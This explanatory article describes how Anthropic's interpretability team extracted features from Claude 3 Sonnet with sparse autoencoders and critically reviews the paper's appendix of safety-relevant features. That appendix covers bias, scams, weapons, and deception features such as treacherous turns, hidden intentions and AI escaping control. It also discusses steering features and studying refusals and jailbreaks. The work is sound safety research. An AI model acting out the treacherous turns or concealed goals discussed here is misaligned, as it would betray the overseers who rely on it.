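# Features for bias, hate, scams and other harms in Anthropic's Claude models

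## How a dictionary of features is made from Claude's internal activity

The AI company Anthropic develops a family of large language models called Claude. In May 2024 its interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside such models, reported that it had extracted millions of "features" from one of them, Claude 3 Sonnet. A feature is a pattern in the model's internal activity that tends to appear when the text concerns one thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or an error in a computer program. Some features respond to racist claims, slurs, scam emails, manipulation, crime or insecure code. The team listed these separately because they might matter for safety.

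*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes the method and the results. Anthropic published the paper on its website on May 21, 2024, but didn't post it to the preprint server arXiv until May 2026, so a citation dated 2026 still refers to work on a 2024 model. That model was the March 4, 2024 version of the finetuned Claude 3.0 Sonnet, which customers were using when the paper came out.

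### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's vector separately, using many simple units called neurons. Each part adds its output to the token's vector rather than replacing it, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a score for each possible next token.

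Templeton and colleagues took their vectors from the residual stream at the middle layer. They expected abstract concepts to be easiest to find there, and the residual stream is smaller than the MLP layer, which made the work cheaper. They also worried that a model may build up a single feature across several layers, and the residual stream at least adds together whatever the earlier layers have contributed. What later layers add is out of reach of this method. (Anthropic's later dictionaries for Claude 3.5 Haiku, called cross-layer transcoders, cover all the layers.)

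### Why single neurons are hard to read

Looking at a model's neurons one at a time mostly fails to show what the model is representing. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* gives the example of one neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. There is also no reason to expect any single coordinate of the residual stream to mean anything, because one could apply a linear transformation to the coordinates, reverse it in the weights that follow, and have a model that behaves identically.

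*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out the explanation that Anthropic's later work relies on. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. If a model gives each concept one of these directions, it can store far more concepts than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The drawback is interference, because activity along one direction also registers faintly along the others. Interference stays low if most concepts are absent from most text, since few directions are then in use at once.

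To show that this can happen, Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented only the two most important. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network represented four of them, in two opposed pairs. When each was absent from 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

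Elhage and colleagues left open how far this carries over to large language models. A neuron that responds to many things is weak evidence for superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that rotating a set of perpendicular directions also produces such neurons, without any crowding. But if the activity at each token is a sum of a few directions from a very large set, as the hypothesis suggests, it may be possible to recover those directions from enough examples of the sums. Statisticians call this dictionary learning. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* (October 2023) reports using it to split a layer of 512 neurons in a small transformer into more than 4,000 features.

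### The sparse autoencoder

Researchers build the dictionary by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler network, on recorded activity from the language model. The language model stays unchanged. The residual stream vector at one token, **x**, contains D numbers. The researchers first rescale all the vectors by the same constant so that their average squared length is D.

The encoder comes first. Each feature i has a learned vector **e**ᵢ and a learned offset bᵢ, and its value is

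fᵢ(**x**) = ReLU(**e**ᵢ · **x** + bᵢ)

The dot product measures how far **x** extends along **e**ᵢ. ReLU turns any negative result into zero, so a feature is either off or has a positive strength.

The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector. Each feature has a second learned vector **d**ᵢ, and the decoder adds these up in proportion to the feature values, along with a constant vector **b**:

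**x̂** = **b** + Σᵢ fᵢ(**x**) **d**ᵢ

Training adjusts all the learned numbers to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over a large sample of tokens:

L = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(**x**) ‖**d**ᵢ‖

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows with the total amount of feature activity, and λ sets its weight. The penalty is meant to keep the number of active features small. Without it, an autoencoder with millions of features could rebuild **x** very well by using thousands of them at once, which would be too many for a person to interpret.

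The penalty includes the length ‖**d**ᵢ‖ because training could otherwise shrink every fᵢ and lengthen every **d**ᵢ to match, which would bring the penalty near zero without changing the reconstruction. The team's 2023 work had prevented this by fixing the length of each **d**ᵢ at one. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the team called the new penalty probably its most important change since then. The product fᵢ‖**d**ᵢ‖ is therefore the natural measure of a feature's strength, and "activation" means this product from here on. For Sonnet, the team set λ to 5, a value that is meaningful only given the rescaling of **x**.

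The training loss rewards accurate reconstructions that use few features. It has no term for scams, slurs or any other kind of meaning, but researchers hope that people will be able to interpret the directions it produces. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that the loss is a proxy and that they have no ground truth to check it against.

As a small example, Shi and colleagues use three features in two dimensions, with directions 120° apart: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). Let the encoder and decoder both use these directions, with all offsets at zero.

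| Features present | Vector **x** | Dot products with A, B, C | After ReLU | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at strength 2 | (2, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) |
| A and B, both at 2 | (1, 1.73) | 1, 1, −2 | 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) |
| A, B and C, all at 2 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) |

With one feature present, ReLU removes the interference and recovery is perfect. With two, each is recovered at half its true strength. With all three, the directions cancel, and no decoder could distinguish the result from a vector with no features present. Accurate recovery depends on features rarely occurring together, or on there being enough dimensions that their directions overlap much less than these do.

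Now let **x** be (2, 0.3), where the 0.3 comes from something the dictionary has no feature for. The encoder again gives A = 2 and zero for the others, so the reconstruction is (2, 0) and the squared error is 0.09. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 and the loss is 0.29. Training can reduce the loss slightly by lowering A to 1.95. The error rises to 0.0925, but the penalty falls to 0.195, so the loss falls to 0.2875. The L1 penalty therefore makes the autoencoder give active features values that are too low. Templeton and colleagues call this effect shrinkage, list it among the known faults of their dictionaries, and believe it does significant harm.

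### The three Sonnet dictionaries

The team trained three SAEs on the same layer of Sonnet, and people refer to them by their rounded sizes.

| Dictionary | Features | Dead features | Features left (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

A dead feature is one that never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. Without its dead features, the largest dictionary has about a third as many features as its name implies.

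In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. For the 34M dictionary, that is about one in 40,000 of its live features. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in Sonnet's activity. Anything the model represents in the remaining variance, up to 35%, will not appear in any list of features.

The dictionaries also lack features for some concepts that Sonnet can recall. Sonnet could name every London borough when asked, but the team found features for only about 60% of them in the 34M dictionary. How often a concept appears in text explains much of this gap. Across chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, a dictionary became more likely than not to have a feature for a concept once the concept's frequency passed a threshold slightly below one divided by the dictionary's number of live features. By that rule, a concept that appears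 once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with roughly a billion live features. An uncommon kind of scam or an obscure slur could therefore easily lack its own feature, though Sonnet might still represent it, perhaps through several broader features that are active together.

The features appear to capture information that individual neurons do not. For 82% of features in a random sample from the 1M dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. It is much harder to establish whether Sonnet itself computes with these features. Shi and colleagues argue that a wide dictionary supplies candidate directions but cannot by itself show that the model computes with them. They also cite a 2026 experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones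 on several standard evaluations. This is a reason to want more evidence than a good score before trusting a feature.

### Feature IDs, top examples and labels

Each published feature has an ID, such as 34M/15460472 for the scam email feature. The first part names the dictionary and the second is the feature's number within it. The feature numbers are arbitrary and do not match between dictionaries. The features do not match one to one either. A single San Francisco feature in the 1M dictionary corresponds to two in the 4M dictionary and eleven narrower ones in the 34M dictionary, which researchers call feature splitting. The number of features on a topic therefore depends as much on the size of the dictionary as on the model.

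To find out what a feature responds to, the team ran a large body of text through Sonnet and collected the passages where the feature was most active, called its top examples. The paper usually prints a handful from the top 20, with each token shaded by activation. The team also sampled passages at random from evenly spaced bands of activation between zero and the maximum, since passages that activate a feature weakly can look quite different from those that activate it strongly.

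The team trained the dictionaries on text that resembled parts of Sonnet's own pretraining data, which Anthropic does not release. The published examples come from two public research collections: Common Crawl (a scrape of the web) and The Pile (without its "books3" portion). Many are visibly forum threads or film subtitles. Neither the training text nor these collections included conversations in the "Human:" and "Assistant:" format that Anthropic uses to finetune Claude. The dictionaries do work on such conversations, and even on images, which were also missing from the training text. But the top examples of a harm feature show what it responds to in web pages and subtitles, so a reader has to infer what it does when a user asks Claude for something.

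The last step is to label each feature with a short description. Claude wrote most of the labels for the safety list, and people wrote the rest. A label is best read as a guess about what the feature's examples have in common.

### Clamping

Top examples show what turns a feature on, but a feature that responds reliably to scam emails might still have no effect on what the model writes next. To test for effects, Templeton and colleagues set a feature to a chosen value while the model ran, a method they call clamping or feature steering.

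The SAE's reconstruction is imperfect, so simply swapping it in for the real activity would damage the model in ways that have nothing to do with the feature under test. The team avoids this by splitting the activity into two parts:

**x** = SAE(**x**) + error(**x**)

The team changes one feature's activation in the dictionary's reconstruction of the activity vector **x**, leaves the reconstruction error unchanged, adds the two back together and runs the remaining layers on the sum. If the feature's original activation was a, the chosen value is c, and **u** is the feature's direction scaled to length one, the new vector is **x** + (c − a)**u**, because everything else cancels out. The team does this at every token in both the prompt and the model's reply.

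The paper gives clamping values as multiples of a feature's maximum, which is the highest activation the feature reached anywhere in the SAE's training data. In the toy case, suppose B's maximum is 1. Clamping B to 5× its maximum when **x** is (2, 0.3) gives roughly (−0.5, 4.6), a vector more than twice as long as the original and pointing mostly along B. When hundreds of features are active in a much larger space, the clamped feature may not dominate as much, but its activation is still higher than any text in the training data produced.

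The team usually had to set features beyond their natural range to get interesting results. It suggested that this was because related features normally fire together, so changing one alone has to make up for the others. Most of its experiments used values between −10 and 10 times the feature's maximum. A negative value, which the encoder can never produce, subtracts the feature's direction from the activity. At around 100 times the maximum in either direction, the output typically broke down, for instance into one token repeated endlessly. Within the workable range, the effects could be very specific. With the Golden Gate Bridge feature at 10 times its maximum, Sonnet said it was the bridge when asked about its physical form. According to Anthropic, it went on to bring up the bridge in reply to almost anything.

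## What the published list contains

The list is in an appendix to *Scaling Monosemanticity*, under the title "More safety-relevant features". It has 90 features under 11 headings. Each entry gives a feature's ID and a short label, and in the web version of the paper the ID links to passages that activate the feature. Of the 90 features, 68 come from the 34M dictionary, 22 from the 1M dictionary and none from the 4M dictionary.

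| Heading | From 1M | From 34M | Total | Subject of one entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and misinformation | 1 | 13 | 14 | Gender stereotypes |
| Software exploits and vulnerabilities | 2 | 1 | 3 | Backdoors in code |
| Toxicity, hate, and abuse | 0 | 6 | 6 | Racist claims about crime |
| Power-seeking behaviour | 5 | 2 | 7 | Desire to seize power |
| Dangers of artificial intelligence | 0 | 11 | 11 | AI that improves itself |
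| Dangerous or criminal behaviour | 4 | 7 | 11 | Scam emails |
| Weapons of mass destruction, and catastrophic risks | 2 | 12 | 14 | Smallpox |
| Deception and social manipulation | 1 | 9 | 10 | People who trick others |
| Situational awareness | 5 | 0 | 5 | Spying on someone |
| Representations of self | 0 | 6 | 6 | Limitations of ChatGPT |
| Politics | 2 | 1 | 3 | Criticism of Republicans |
| **Total** | **22** | **68** | **90** | |

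These counts are weak evidence about Sonnet itself. The team picked the entries out of millions of features, and feature splitting can give one subject several entries. Under weapons, for instance, 34M/16424715 and 34M/13801823 both concern altering viruses so that they spread more easily or do more damage. Templeton and colleagues describe the entries only as "potentially relevant" to research on model safety, and quite a few would not meet a stricter standard.

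### Bias and hate

The body of the paper discusses only one bias feature in detail, because the texts that most strongly activate the others tend to be very offensive. The appendix lists the rest, mostly under two headings. The labels below are shortened.

| Heading | ID | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and misinformation | 34M/3104705 | Whether women should hold power in government or leadership |
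| | 34M/1614120 | Gender roles, particularly attitudes towards working mothers |
| | 34M/13259199 | Gender stereotypes about behaviour, traits and roles |
| | 34M/29046097 | Women's capabilities and achievements, often in favourable contrast to men's |
| | 1M/475061 | Unrealistic beauty standards |
| | 34M/30611751 | Muslims and Islam in association with terrorism and extremism |
| | 34M/10007592 | Racist, bigoted or hateful views of ethnic or religious groups |
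| | 34M/31619155 | American exceptionalism |
| | 34M/1268180 | Truth, facts, democracy and the defence of democratic institutions |
| | 34M/32964098 | Debunking of myths and misconceptions |
| | 34M/10703715 | Deepfake videos, media manipulation and the spread of misinformation |
| | 34M/13027110 | Misinformation, conspiracy theories and opposition to COVID-19 vaccines |
| | 34M/31749434 | Obviously exaggerated praise of things, especially in advertisements |
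| | 34M/19415708 | Insincere or sarcastic praise |
| Toxicity, hate, and abuse | 34M/27216484 | Insulting or derogatory language, especially against minorities and religions |
| | 34M/13890342 | Racist claims about crime |
| | 34M/3336924 | Racist slurs, particularly the N-word |
| | 34M/18759140 | Slurs, especially about sexual orientation and gender identity |
| | 34M/31693159 | Profanity, vulgarity and obscenity |
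| | 34M/27803518 | Violence, malice, extremism, hatred and threats |

Five of the six toxicity entries each describe a kind of offensive language or claim. The sixth, 34M/27803518, is a broad feature for violence and hostility.

The bias heading is much more mixed. Of its 14 entries, five concern gender or beauty standards, three concern religion, ethnicity or nationality, four concern the reliability of information, and two concern kinds of empty praise. Only a few labels describe prejudice directly. Others describe something close to its opposite, such as text about women's achievements, the debunking of myths, or the defence of democratic institutions. Such features could still be useful to a safety researcher, who might want to strengthen them or see when they stop activating. But citing the appendix as a list of 90 harmful things inside Claude would be a mistake.

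Even the labels that sound bad usually name a topic without indicating what the text says about it. Thirty-six of the 90 labels begin with "discussion", "description", "mention", "reference" or "concept", in the singular or plural. The label of 34M/3104705 covers arguments both for and against women leading governments. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), a follow-up study on the same model, notes that automatic labels capture the topic of a feature's texts but do not necessarily indicate its direction. A feature with "discrimination" in its label may respond to complaints about discrimination as well as to examples of it.

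The features themselves may be part of the reason. Templeton and colleagues found that a single feature often responds both to a thing and to abstract discussion of it, which they consider a hopeful sign. If the training text for a dictionary includes discussion of some danger, the resulting feature might also respond to real instances that the training text lacked. But the fact that such a feature fires is not enough to tell whether the text is a racist post or a sociology paper about racist posts.

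The labels may also understate what the features cover. The team notes that although a racist screed is often what activates a bias feature most, weaker activations can correspond to subtler discrimination, at least in some cases. A label based on the most extreme texts would miss this. (How well the labels fit is the subject of a later section.)

### Scams, crime and code

The next table covers the headings for crime and for software, again with shortened labels.

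| Heading | ID | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous or criminal behaviour | 34M/15460472 | Contents of scam or spam emails |
| | 1M/106594 | Criminal behaviour of various kinds |
| | 34M/6799349 | Violence, illegality, discrimination, sexual content and other offensive subjects |
| | 34M/33413594 | How to make drugs, often illegal ones |
| | 34M/31076473 | Chemicals for the illegal manufacture of drugs and explosives |
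| | 1M/271068 | Making weapons or drugs |
| | 34M/30013579 | How easily people can get or build weapons and other dangerous technologies |
| | 34M/4403980 | Bomb-making, improvised weapons and terrorist tactics |
| | 1M/411804 | People planning terrorist attacks |
| | 1M/602330 | Concern about terrorism or other malicious attacks |
| | 34M/25358058 | Terrorists, rogue groups or states acquiring weapons of mass destruction |
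| Software exploits and vulnerabilities | 1M/598678 | The word "vulnerability" in the context of security |
| | 1M/947328 | Phishing or spoofing attacks |
| | 34M/1385669 | Backdoors in code |

Eight of the 11 crime entries concern drugs, weapons or terrorism, and two are broad features for crime or offensive subjects in general. The scam email feature is the only entry for a specific kind of everyday crime. The paper discusses it because a model that wrote scam emails at mass scale would be a problem, even though a single one does only modest harm.

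The features related to fraud are listed under three headings. Scam emails are under crime. Phishing, in which an attacker poses as someone trustworthy to obtain a password or other secret, is under software exploits. Credit card theft appears only in the label of feature 1M/954062, which is under power-seeking.

The software heading has three entries. One, 1M/598678, is labeled as a feature for a single word in one sense. Another is for phishing, a type of attack that need not involve any code. The third is for backdoors, which are hidden ways into a program or system. None of the three labels describes insecure code in general. The team found a feature for that, 1M/570621, but discusses it only in the body of the paper.

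### Deception and manipulation

Four of the ten entries under deception are straightforward. They cover people who fool or trick others (34M/25989927), people who pretend or lie about what they have done (34M/23320237), people or institutions that mislead the public (34M/20985499), and people who are deceived (34M/31338952).

Another four concern hidden intentions: getting close to someone for an ulterior motive (34M/25694321), seeming harmless while being dangerous (1M/705666), biding one's time until the right moment (34M/24580545), and exposing one's true goals after some triggering event (34M/29589962). In the body of the paper, the last has the label "Treacherous turns". AI safety researchers use that term for an AI that cooperates until it is strong enough to stop. The passages printed for the feature describe more ordinary betrayals. In one, a website wins users over and fills up with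 advertisements once it dominates its market. In another, a prosecutor breaks a promise after the defendant admits the charges.

The last two entries need not involve deceit. The label of 34M/19922975 is about expressing empathy or relating to another person's experience, and the printed examples are lines of dialogue, such as one orphan telling another that they have this in common. The body of the paper groups this feature with sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, which may explain why the team thought it relevant. The paper gives no similar indication of why it includes 34M/12576250, whose label, "Text expressing an opinion, argument or stance on a topic", would fit a large share of the text on the internet.

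Feature 34M/21750411, for influence and manipulation, best matches the words "social manipulation" but is missing from this heading. Its printed examples include advice on getting back into a boss's good graces.

### The other six headings

The remaining 46 entries are further from bias, hate and scams. Nine of the 14 weapons entries concern biological agents, and the others cover chemical weapons and hazardous substances, making a nuclear weapon, and catastrophes in general. The 11 entries on the dangers of AI include machines that escape human control, warnings from prominent figures, and *Universal Paperclips*, a computer game about an AI that makes paperclips. The power-seeking entries cover world domination, villainous plots and political revolution. The five entries for situational awareness include spying and sudden unease, and the six for representations of self include ghosts and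 the limitations of chatbots. In the politics category, one feature is for support for Donald Trump, one for criticism of the left and one for criticism of the right.

### Entries in odd places

The strangest placement is that of 1M/954062, which is listed under power-seeking even though its label covers harm and abuse, including drug-related harm, credit card theft and the sexual exploitation of minors. It would fit better under crime or abuse.

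Feature 1M/954062 may be more important than its position suggests. In the body of the paper, the team asks which features push Sonnet towards the word "cannot" when a user asks how to make methamphetamine. The feature with the strongest attribution is a "general harm-related feature", active on texts about drugs, credit card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. The team gives no ID for it and does not link to its examples, which it calls unpleasant. Its description is similar to the label of 1M/954062, so the two may well be the same feature, but the paper does not confirm this.

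A few other entries also seem out of place:

- Sarcastic praise (34M/19415708) is under bias and misinformation, although the body of the paper discusses it with sycophancy.
- Betrayal and double-crossing (1M/671917) is under power-seeking, while biding one's time is under deception.
- Incorporeal spirits and ghosts (34M/32218880) is under representations of self.

When the team asked Sonnet questions about itself, such as how it felt, the most active features included one for ghosts, souls and angels (1M/885402). This is a different feature from the one listed under "self", but it suggests why ghosts belong there.

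The heading "Situational awareness" is harder to defend. In AI safety, the term usually means a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether it is being tested. The labels of the five features here describe realising that one has misread a situation, spying on someone, secretly gathering information, feeling suddenly uneasy, and understanding a hidden meaning. Text from a thriller could activate all five, and they might also be active when Claude suspects a test, but the labels provide no evidence of that.

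The ID is the only safe way to look up a feature, because headings and labels vary. The paper labels feature 34M/25499719 "Discussion of the threat of biological weapons" in the appendix but "Developing biological weapons" in the body, which sounds more like instructions for making them.

### What the appendix leaves out

The appendix is not an index to the rest of the paper. Its safety section identifies 31 features by ID, and only eight of them reappear in the appendix. Fifteen of the missing features relate to Sonnet's representation of itself and of dialogue. The other eight are these:

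| ID | Subject of the feature | Topic in the body of the paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1M/570621 | Security vulnerabilities in code | Unsafe code |
| 1M/1013764 | Bugs and exceptions in code | Unsafe code |
| 34M/24442848 | Awareness of gender bias in professions | Bias |
| 1M/847723 | Sycophantic praise | Sycophancy |
| 34M/21750411 | Influence and manipulation | Deception and power-seeking |
| 1M/268551 | Secrecy or discreetness | Deception and power-seeking |
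| 1M/284095 | Internal conflicts and dilemmas | Case study on deception |
| 1M/560566 | Openness and honesty | Case study on deception |

The paper's longest list therefore omits several of the paper's best-known examples. Adding the 23 missing features to the 90 listed gives 113.

The dictionaries contain more features of this kind than the paper lists. *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus et al., October 2024) lists 29 features from the same model for a study of social bias. Four of them were in the May appendix, and a fifth was the gender bias awareness feature. The other 24 were new. Two of these are for age discrimination and one is for the inclusion of disabled people, subjects that no label in the May appendix mentions. Others are for political neutrality and for the idea that immigrants take jobs from native workers.

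In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a June 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, Robert Aizi looked in the 34M dictionary for a counterpart to each of the 22 appendix entries from the 1M dictionary. Aizi found counterparts for seven, including the two features for biological weapons, and none for the other 15. If a dictionary with 32 times as many features has lost most of the concepts found by a smaller one, then whether training finds any particular concept may be partly luck, and a safety team could not count on having the feature it needed.

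A weakness of Aizi's search is that it covered only the published entries. One commenter replied that nobody should treat the list as exhaustive, and estimated an 80% chance that, with access to Anthropic's feature browser, one could find 34M counterparts for at least some of the 15 features. Aizi agreed that this was plausible, but wondered how the team had found its features, since some formed such neat pairs across the two dictionaries.

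The October list supports the commenter. One of Aizi's 15 unmatched entries was 1M/461441, for criticism of left-wing politics and Democrats, and Durmus and colleagues list a feature that fires strongly on mentions of left-wing, progressive or liberal politics. The match is loose, since a mention of the left need not be criticism, but it's about as close as some of the seven pairs Aizi accepted. A feature's absence from the appendix is therefore poor evidence that the dictionary lacks it. Aizi's broader worry could still be right, given the gaps the team found with the London boroughs.

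### Whether a feature's existence shows anything about behaviour

Templeton and colleagues warn more than once against concluding that a commercial product is racist, fraudulent or scheming because it contains features for racist slurs, scam emails and biding one's time. They distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying in the real world. A feature for deception is evidence that a model knows about lies, but is not by itself evidence that it lies in the real world. They do not think the mere existence of these features should change anyone's view of how dangerous models are.

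Their main reason is that such features should be expected. Pretraining teaches a model to predict a huge variety of text, including many stories of betrayal, flattery and killer robots. A model that could not represent a double-cross would be worse at predicting the next line of a spy film. Researchers also already knew that models can produce harmful text if they lack adequate safety training, or if a user "jailbreaks" them with a prompt that gets around it. The new development, in the team's view, was the ability to find these features in large numbers and intervene on them.

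A model also needs to represent harmful things to avoid them. In its plain-language summary of the paper, Anthropic presumes that the scam email feature helps Claude recognise such emails and warn users not to reply. The paper similarly suggests that Claude might use features for dangerous AI when explaining that Anthropic trained it to be harmless. Both are suggestions rather than findings, but they show how the same feature could be part of good or bad behaviour.

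Anthropic writes that the sycophantic praise feature does not mean Claude will be sycophantic, "merely that it could be", but a capacity for harm is still relevant to safety. The team's steering experiments, described in a later section, suggest that some of these features can affect what Sonnet writes. The team sees the existence of the features as at least a reason to study when they activate.

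The paper lists several questions of this kind for future work, including which features must be active or inactive for Claude to give advice on producing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which activate during a jailbreak, and whether features could be used to detect that further training had made bad behaviour more likely. Readers cannot answer these questions from the appendix, because its example passages include no conversations between Claude and its users.

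## How the features were found and chosen for publication

The 34M dictionary has about 12 million live features, too many for anyone to read through, so Templeton and colleagues used several methods to search for the ones they wanted. Automatic labels made all of these methods more effective, because a researcher could skim short descriptions instead of opening each feature's examples. But someone skimming labels can easily miss a useful feature whose label is wrong.

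### Searching with prompts

The team began most searches by running a prompt about the concept of interest through Sonnet and looking at which features were most active on one token, usually the last. For the token "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active features in the 34M dictionary were for the bridge itself, the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases involving "Golden Gate", the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu.

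Results are often messy because the most active features may concern a prompt's punctuation, grammar or individual words. For example, a researcher might look for a fraud feature by using a fake letter from a prince who needs help moving money. The letter would probably activate features for formal greetings, royalty and bank transfers, and the fraud feature might rank well below them.

To get around this, the team used sets of prompts and kept only the features that were active on all of them. It often added "negative" prompts, which lacked the concept, and discarded any feature that was active on those. In the fraud example, the positive prompts could be scam emails with different stories, and the negative ones could be genuine business letters. Features for greetings and bank transfers would also be active on the genuine letters, so the team would discard them. Claude wrote some of the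 prompts, including examples of AIs pretending to be good.

Templeton and colleagues report one search of this type in detail. The positive prompts were four questions to Sonnet about itself, such as "How do you feel?", and the negative prompt was a question about the weather. The 12 features they list include the ghost feature mentioned earlier, one for AI that threatens humanity, and one for people who say they are fine without meaning it. The list also includes a feature for quotation marks and reported speech and another for words like "not", so the filter lets some irrelevant features through.

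According to Templeton and colleagues, one or a few well-chosen prompts are typically enough to find relevant features, whereas older methods could require a special dataset for each concept. Looking at active features can also reveal some that the team might not have predicted, such as a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas (1M/284095) that was active just before Sonnet falsely agreed to forget a word. But searching with prompts mostly finds features for things that someone thought to write a prompt about.

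Anthropic still uses contrasting prompts. In a June 2026 update, it mentions using them to pick out groups of relevant features for the system card (a safety report) of Claude Opus 4.6. The update also describes two familiar problems. Many features are "boring" because they track syntax or specific words, and even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of activations. At 300 active features per token, roughly the upper limit for the Sonnet dictionaries, a 1,000-token reply would produce 300,000 activations.

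One possible remedy is to average the model's activity over a whole turn of conversation before training the SAE. Anthropic's researchers tried this on the open model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the resulting features to be the better description of a turn 77% of the time. However, they were worse for picking out one turn from a set of ten, scoring 74% against 95% for ordinary features.

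### Neighbours and a classifier

After finding one good feature, the team could look for others that point in nearly the same direction. The team measured this by cosine similarity, the dot product of two features' decoder vectors after each is scaled to length one. It equals 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. Near the inner conflict feature, Anthropic found features for relationship breakups, conflicting allegiances and the phrase "catch-22".

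This method works across dictionaries because the decoder vectors of all three are directions in the same residual stream, so it might explain the pairs that made Robert Aizi wonder, in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, how the team had found its features. For example, a researcher could have started from the 1M feature for biological weapons and looked up its closest neighbour in the 34M dictionary. This is only a guess, because running one prompt through both dictionaries would also produce pairs. Relying heavily on neighbours would tend to produce near-duplicates, and the published list has some, such as its two entries for engineered viruses.

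For one feature, 1M/570621 (unsafe code), the team trained a linear classifier on a small set of secure and vulnerable code samples. Training fitted a weight to each feature's activity so that the weighted sum would separate the two groups. Features that help separate them are candidates for a closer look.

### Attribution and the word "cannot"

A feature can be very active on a prompt and still have little effect on the model's answer. Attribution is a way to search for features by their estimated effect on the output.

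The researcher first chooses an output token of interest and something to compare it with, which can be another token or the average over all tokens. The model's score for a token is called its logit. Let L be the logit of the chosen token minus the logit used for comparison. Let **g** be the gradient of L with respect to **x**, the residual stream vector at the middle layer. The gradient gives the rate at which L changes as each number in **x** changes slightly. The attribution of feature i at that token is then

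Aᵢ = (**g** · **d**ᵢ) fᵢ(**x**)

where **d**ᵢ is the feature's decoder vector and fᵢ(**x**) is its value. The feature contributes fᵢ(**x**)**d**ᵢ to the reconstruction of **x**. If the rest of the model responded in a perfectly linear way, removing that contribution would lower L by exactly Aᵢ. A positive attribution therefore means that the feature favours the chosen token, and a negative one means that it works against it.

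Attribution gives only an estimate because the model isn't linear. Researchers can test a feature's effect directly through ablation, setting the feature to zero at one token and rerunning the remaining layers. Ablation needs a separate run for each active feature at each position, while attribution covers them all with one gradient calculation, so the team often used attribution to decide which features to ablate.

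The estimate did well on the two prompts where the team made a thorough comparison. Attribution had a correlation of about 0.81 with the effect of ablation, compared with 0.12 for activation. One of the two prompts asks for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Eight of the ten features with the highest attribution were also among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with three of the ten most active features. The feature for the Los Angeles Lakers, Bryant's team, had one of the five largest effects but ranked 70th by activation. Templeton and colleagues call this a "somewhat cherry-picked example" and add that other comparison tokens sometimes produced less obviously relevant features.

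They also applied attribution to a refusal, using the methamphetamine question mentioned earlier. The prompt ended with the first word of Sonnet's reply, "I", and the token of interest was "cannot". The general harm feature ranked first by attribution.

The team does not publish the scores behind this ranking, so the numbers below are invented. They show how such a feature could rank first without being the most active.

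| Hypothetical feature | Value fᵢ | **g** · **d**ᵢ | Attribution towards "cannot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| The word "methamphetamine" | 10 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Step-by-step instructions | 6 | −0.2 | −1.2 |

Of the three features, the word feature is the most active here, but changing the activations along its direction has little effect on how likely "cannot" is. The instructions feature makes "cannot" less likely. A search by activation would rank the harm feature last.

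The result suggests that Sonnet's refusal depended partly on a broad representation of harm, not just on features for drugs or chemistry. But it comes from one prompt, and the team reports no ablation of the feature on that prompt. The feature with the highest attribution may also account for less than half of the total, since many smaller contributions could add up to more. Because the dictionary covers only the middle layer, the ranking cannot include anything that Sonnet represents only in later layers.

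### From search to publication

Eight members of the team found the safety-relevant features. For each feature in the appendix, readers get an ID and a label but not the prompts or method used to find it.

The team moved its more hateful features to the appendix, so the one bias feature that the main text discusses in detail, for awareness of gender imbalances in professions, is among the mildest the team found. Readers who skip the appendix will get a rather gentle impression of these features.

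The team also withheld the general harm feature's ID and examples. If the feature is 1M/954062, readers can find the examples through the appendix. But without confirmation, outsiders can't check what the feature responds to, and the paper's only attribution result about a refusal depends on it.

The appendix does not indicate which labels were written by Claude and which by people. The researchers also used automatic labels to help choose features, so a misleading label could affect both whether a feature was chosen and how it was described, unless someone noticed the problem while reading the examples.

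Anthropic also withheld Sonnet's size, left the units off some plots and used a simplified tokenizer, all for what the team calls safety and competitive reasons. Outsiders therefore don't know how many dimensions each residual stream vector has, or how large the dictionaries are by comparison. Aizi assumed 12,000 dimensions, a figure taken from the older model GPT-3, which would give the 34M dictionary about 2,800 features per dimension. Aizi also gave 30,000 as a likely upper limit, while one commenter guessed about 8,200.

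### What the list can show

A hand-picked list can show that certain features exist. If a feature's top examples come from many different websites and all contain racist slurs, the dictionary has a feature that responds strongly to racist slurs, no matter how many other searches failed. But the team published no list of failed searches, so nobody can calculate a success rate. A team that found 90 of the 100 harms it looked for could publish the same appendix as one that found 90 of 1,000.

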